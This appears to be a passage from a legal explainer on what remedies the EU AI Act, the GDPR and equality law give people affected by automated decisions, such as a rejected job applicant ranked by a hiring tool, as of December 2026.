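A market surveillance authority does not have to investigate a complaint made under Article 85. A complaint with good evidence can still lead to an investigation, because Article 79 of the Act requires an authority to evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. An authority would find it hard to ignore an equality organisation's test results, but the rejected job applicant can offer much less evidence.

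Article 85 does not entitle a complainant to a reply, although some countries' administrative law may require some kind of answer. Under EU law's general principle of good administration, national authorities applying EU law must also give reasons for decisions that harm someone. But an authority that merely puts her letter on file can argue that it has not taken a decision.

Whether she can go to court is less clear. The Charter's guarantee of a remedy covers only rights under EU law, so the answer depends on what Article 85 gives her. If an authority refused to accept complaints, or discarded them unread, she would have a good argument that a national court must hear her. If it read her complaint and did nothing, her case would be much weaker, because the legislators left out enforceable duties to report back to her and to reach a decision. National rules on who may sue also differ. A German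 administrative court would ask whether the rule she relies on protects individuals like her or only the general public, and a rule about how authorities plan inspections is an awkward basis for a claim.

Data protection law is much stronger here. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held, in two cases about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that courts must be able to fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint, including the decision's substance.

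The Digital Omnibus on AI complicates some complaints. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not for other companies that use them. If the applicant's employer bought such a ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise the software company and a national authority would supervise the employer, so a complaint about both companies would involve two regulators.

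The AI Office must publish its decisions on infringements, including any decision to close a case because it found no infringement, so a complainant could read the outcome if the AI Office had opened proceedings. The companies under investigation have rights of defence and access to the file, but the amending regulation gives complainants no such rights.

### Would more complaints make the Act work?

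In *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung acknowledge the right to complain but conclude that the Act lacks adequate oversight and effective redress. They describe public authorities as "twice-removed" from checking compliance, because providers assess their own systems and will probably rely on standards written by private bodies. A provider could sign a false declaration, and nobody would know unless an authority investigated.

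They support this with evidence from product safety. One study they cite compared toy recalls in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, with recalls in the United States, which requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, although recalls also depend on how hard authorities look for dangerous toys. Their other example, the French PIP breast implants, shows that outside certification can also fail. A reputable German notified body had approved the manufacturer's quality system without having to inspect the implants, which contained industrial silicone.

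If Smuha and Yeung are right, a better complaint procedure would solve only part of the problem. An outsider can report a tool that produces visibly odd results, but cannot see that a risk assessment is missing or that the training data were badly chosen. Complaints would help most where affected people, or organisations acting for them, can observe the harm.

The legislators took the opposite view in Recital 170, which describes existing remedies as effective, and they left Articles 85 and 86 unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026. Their position is easier to defend for explanations than for complaints, because the Court of Justice has considerably strengthened the GDPR's explanation rules.

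### What the GDPR already explains

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, a law allows it or the person has given explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

For years, companies could avoid both articles by pointing to a human somewhere in the process. SCHUFA, which sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay their debts, tried this in Case C-634/21. When a bank turned down a loan applicant, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

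The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it, in the words of EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*. Otherwise, only the bank would have had to explain the score, which it had not calculated and might not understand.

The second ruling dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too low. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her the information the GDPR requires.

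In February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in an automated decision, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm or a list of every computational step does not satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

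This explanation could be very useful to the job applicant. She could ask whether she would have reached the top twenty without the two-year gap in her CV.

Getting such an answer can take years, even with the GDPR's stronger remedies. German courts were still ruling on disputes about SCHUFA's scores in 2026. Janal (2026) titled her article on their record *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, changing the EU law principle of effectiveness to a "principle of ineffectiveness". In October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA cannot rely on a blanket claim of trade secrecy and must explain how it weighs each type of data. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. The judges also sent four cases back to Dresden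 for a new hearing, nearly three years after the ruling in Luxembourg.

An explanation may also fail to show whether the decision was wrong. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany found that the most popular technical methods for explaining AI decisions cannot, for mathematical reasons, show this. An applicant might learn that her career break lowered her rank, but she would need results for many applicants to learn whether the tool treats women worse than men.

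### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 matters most when an official or recruiter has actually read the person's file, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.

The number of such people depends on how courts read the SCHUFA ruling. If a recruiter opens every CV but nearly always follows the ranking, the applicant can argue that the recruiter "draws strongly on" the ranking, so the ranking is itself an automated decision and the GDPR applies. The argument is plausible but not certain to succeed, because the Court wanted to close a gap between two separate organisations, SCHUFA and the bank, and there is no such gap when an employer runs the tool on its own computers.

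The Court is still deciding what Article 22 covers. In Case C-568/25, an Austrian consumer association is suing the online shop Universal Versand for automatically refusing some customers options such as payment in instalments because of their credit rating. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), the Austrian court asked whether this counts as automated decision-making under the GDPR.

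Article 86 gives way to explanation rights elsewhere in EU law, so the more decisions the GDPR covers, the less remains for Article 86. The words "to the extent" in this clause fit better with a narrow reading, on which a person keeps whatever Article 86 offers beyond the GDPR. The clause could also be read as removing Article 86 from every case in which the GDPR requires an explanation. On the narrow reading, a person might get the logic of the score from the credit agency under the GDPR and an account of the score's role in the decision from the bank under Article 86.

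Recital 171 sets a stricter test than Article 86, requiring that a decision be based "mainly" on the system's output. A decision-maker who relies mainly on a score almost certainly draws strongly on it, so the GDPR probably applies already. If courts followed the recital and also read the "to the extent" clause broadly, Article 86 would cover hardly any decisions that the GDPR does not already cover. This is a good reason to follow the wording of the article instead.

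Enforcement is weaker too. The AI Act has nothing like the GDPR's complaint and court procedures for someone refused an explanation under Article 86. She does have a strong argument under Article 47 of the Charter that national courts must enforce a right she holds against a named deployer. Article 86 is not on the Act's list of breaches that can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Member states must set their own penalties for refusing an explanation, except where enforcement falls to the AI Office, which can also fine breaches that are not on the list.

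### The Bulgarian cases

The first attempt to have the Court of Justice interpret Article 86 came from a dispute over a phone bill. The mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer for unpaid charges and for compensation after ending the contract early. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent the Court of Justice seventeen questions, listed in EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). They included whether Article 86 lets the customer learn how the software had calculated the bill, and whether a judge may demand the source code.

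The case was a poor test of Article 86 because the article did not yet apply, as Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) pointed out, and because Annex III does not list software that calculates phone bills. In July 2025 the Sofia court sent a second set of questions in the same dispute. The Court of Justice dismissed that request as manifestly inadmissible in December because it contained too little information, according to EUR-Lex's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). The order did not interpret Article 86.

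In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still treated the original Yettel case and Case C-245/25, another reference from the same Sofia court, as awaiting a decision. Smith thought that neither case could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet", and that both had problems beyond timing.

The other case, which EU Law Radar lists as pending, is a dispute between two insurers in which a court expert used software with AI elements to prepare a report. The Sofia court asks how much the expert must explain, and whether a national court may seek an interpretation of rules that have entered into force but do not apply yet. The answer to the second question could clarify how early people can bring Article 86 before the Court, though a dispute between insurers is unlikely to settle an employer's duties to a rejected applicant.

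### Which rules apply in December 2026

The legislators signed the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before most of the Act was due to apply. The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, gives two reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The main dates are now these:

| Rules | Apply from |
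|---|---|
| Most bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to complain (Article 85) and right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties, for instance for chatbots | 2 August 2026, with some exceptions |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Classification and main duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

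Articles 85 and 86 kept their original date because they are in Chapter IX, and the legislators postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for all provisions that were not already in force or postponed by the amendment.

The right to complain now exists everywhere in the EU, but there are few duties whose breach people can complain about. Since 2 December, a woman whose face appears in a fake nude image has been able to complain about the company behind the app. A worker can also complain if her employer uses AI to read emotions from her face, which the AI Act bans in the workplace except for medical or safety purposes. A complaint that a provider failed to test a hiring tool for bias would be premature, because providers do not have that duty yet.

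Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that receive complaints, but the legislators were still citing delays eleven months later. People in a country without a designated authority have a right to complain under EU law but no obvious place to send a complaint.

### Does Article 86 work before the high-risk rules do?

The right to an explanation covers decisions based on "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027.

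The right to an explanation in Article 86 arguably applies already. Annex III is part of the Act and anyone can read it. The legislators set a separate date for Articles 102 to 110, so they could have postponed Article 86 as well. On this reading, a bank that relies on an AI credit score has owed its customers explanations since August.

The case against is stronger. Annex III describes the systems it lists as high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(2)". Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and without that exemption nobody can say for certain which systems are covered.

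Under the second paragraph of the revised Article 111, the Act applies to companies that provide or use a high-risk system from before the relevant starting date only if the system's design later changes significantly. The Act's bans apply to older systems regardless. The recitals suggest that the relevant date is in December 2027. If so, every hiring tool on sale today predates it, and employers using those tools do not yet have to explain anything under Article 86.

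This exemption could last much longer than the postponement. According to Recital 39, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A company could therefore start selling a ranking tool in November 2027 and sell the same version to a new employer in 2030, and a person that employer rejects might still have no right to an explanation under the Act. Software usually changes more often than a lift or a toy, so many tools will lose the exemption. But the companies will be the first to judge whether an update is a "significant" change of design, and they have an obvious interest in keeping the exemption.

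Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An old system used by a benefits office therefore has a final deadline, unlike one that a private company uses on job applicants.

### Compensation

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to win damages. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some circumstances could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI output or failure that led to the harm. Both changes would have helped people who cannot find out how a system works. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Parsa, a researcher and lawyer in Brussels, notes the withdrawal in a commentary on the Yettel case, and argues that automating decisions about contracts should lead to stronger protection of fundamental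 rights.

The new Product Liability Directive will be less help to most people in this situation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, and does not require the injured person to prove fault. But it compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. It would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system, but not someone who lost a job opportunity or was refused a loan, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone.

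### The rejected applicant today

The woman whose CV the tool ranked too low can start by asking the employer for her data under the GDPR. If the ranking effectively decided her case, she can also ask for an explanation of how the tool used that data. The employer normally has one month to answer. If it refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and she can claim damages if a breach of the GDPR has harmed her.

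She can also bring a sex discrimination claim. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (Case C-415/10, 2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to see the file on the person who got the job, but that a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of those facts. An employer that won't say whether it used software to rank her therefore takes some risk.

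The AI Act adds little to her options for now. She can send a complaint to the market surveillance authority, but neither the software company's duty to test for bias nor the employer's duty to tell her about the tool applies yet. She can also ask for an explanation under Article 86 and loses nothing by trying, though the employer would have good grounds to refuse.

Her position may be better if she applies for another job in 2028. The employer would have to tell her about the tool and, if she asked, explain its part in the decision, but only if the tool was new or had changed significantly since December 2027. She would probably have to ask the employer whether the tool met either condition.
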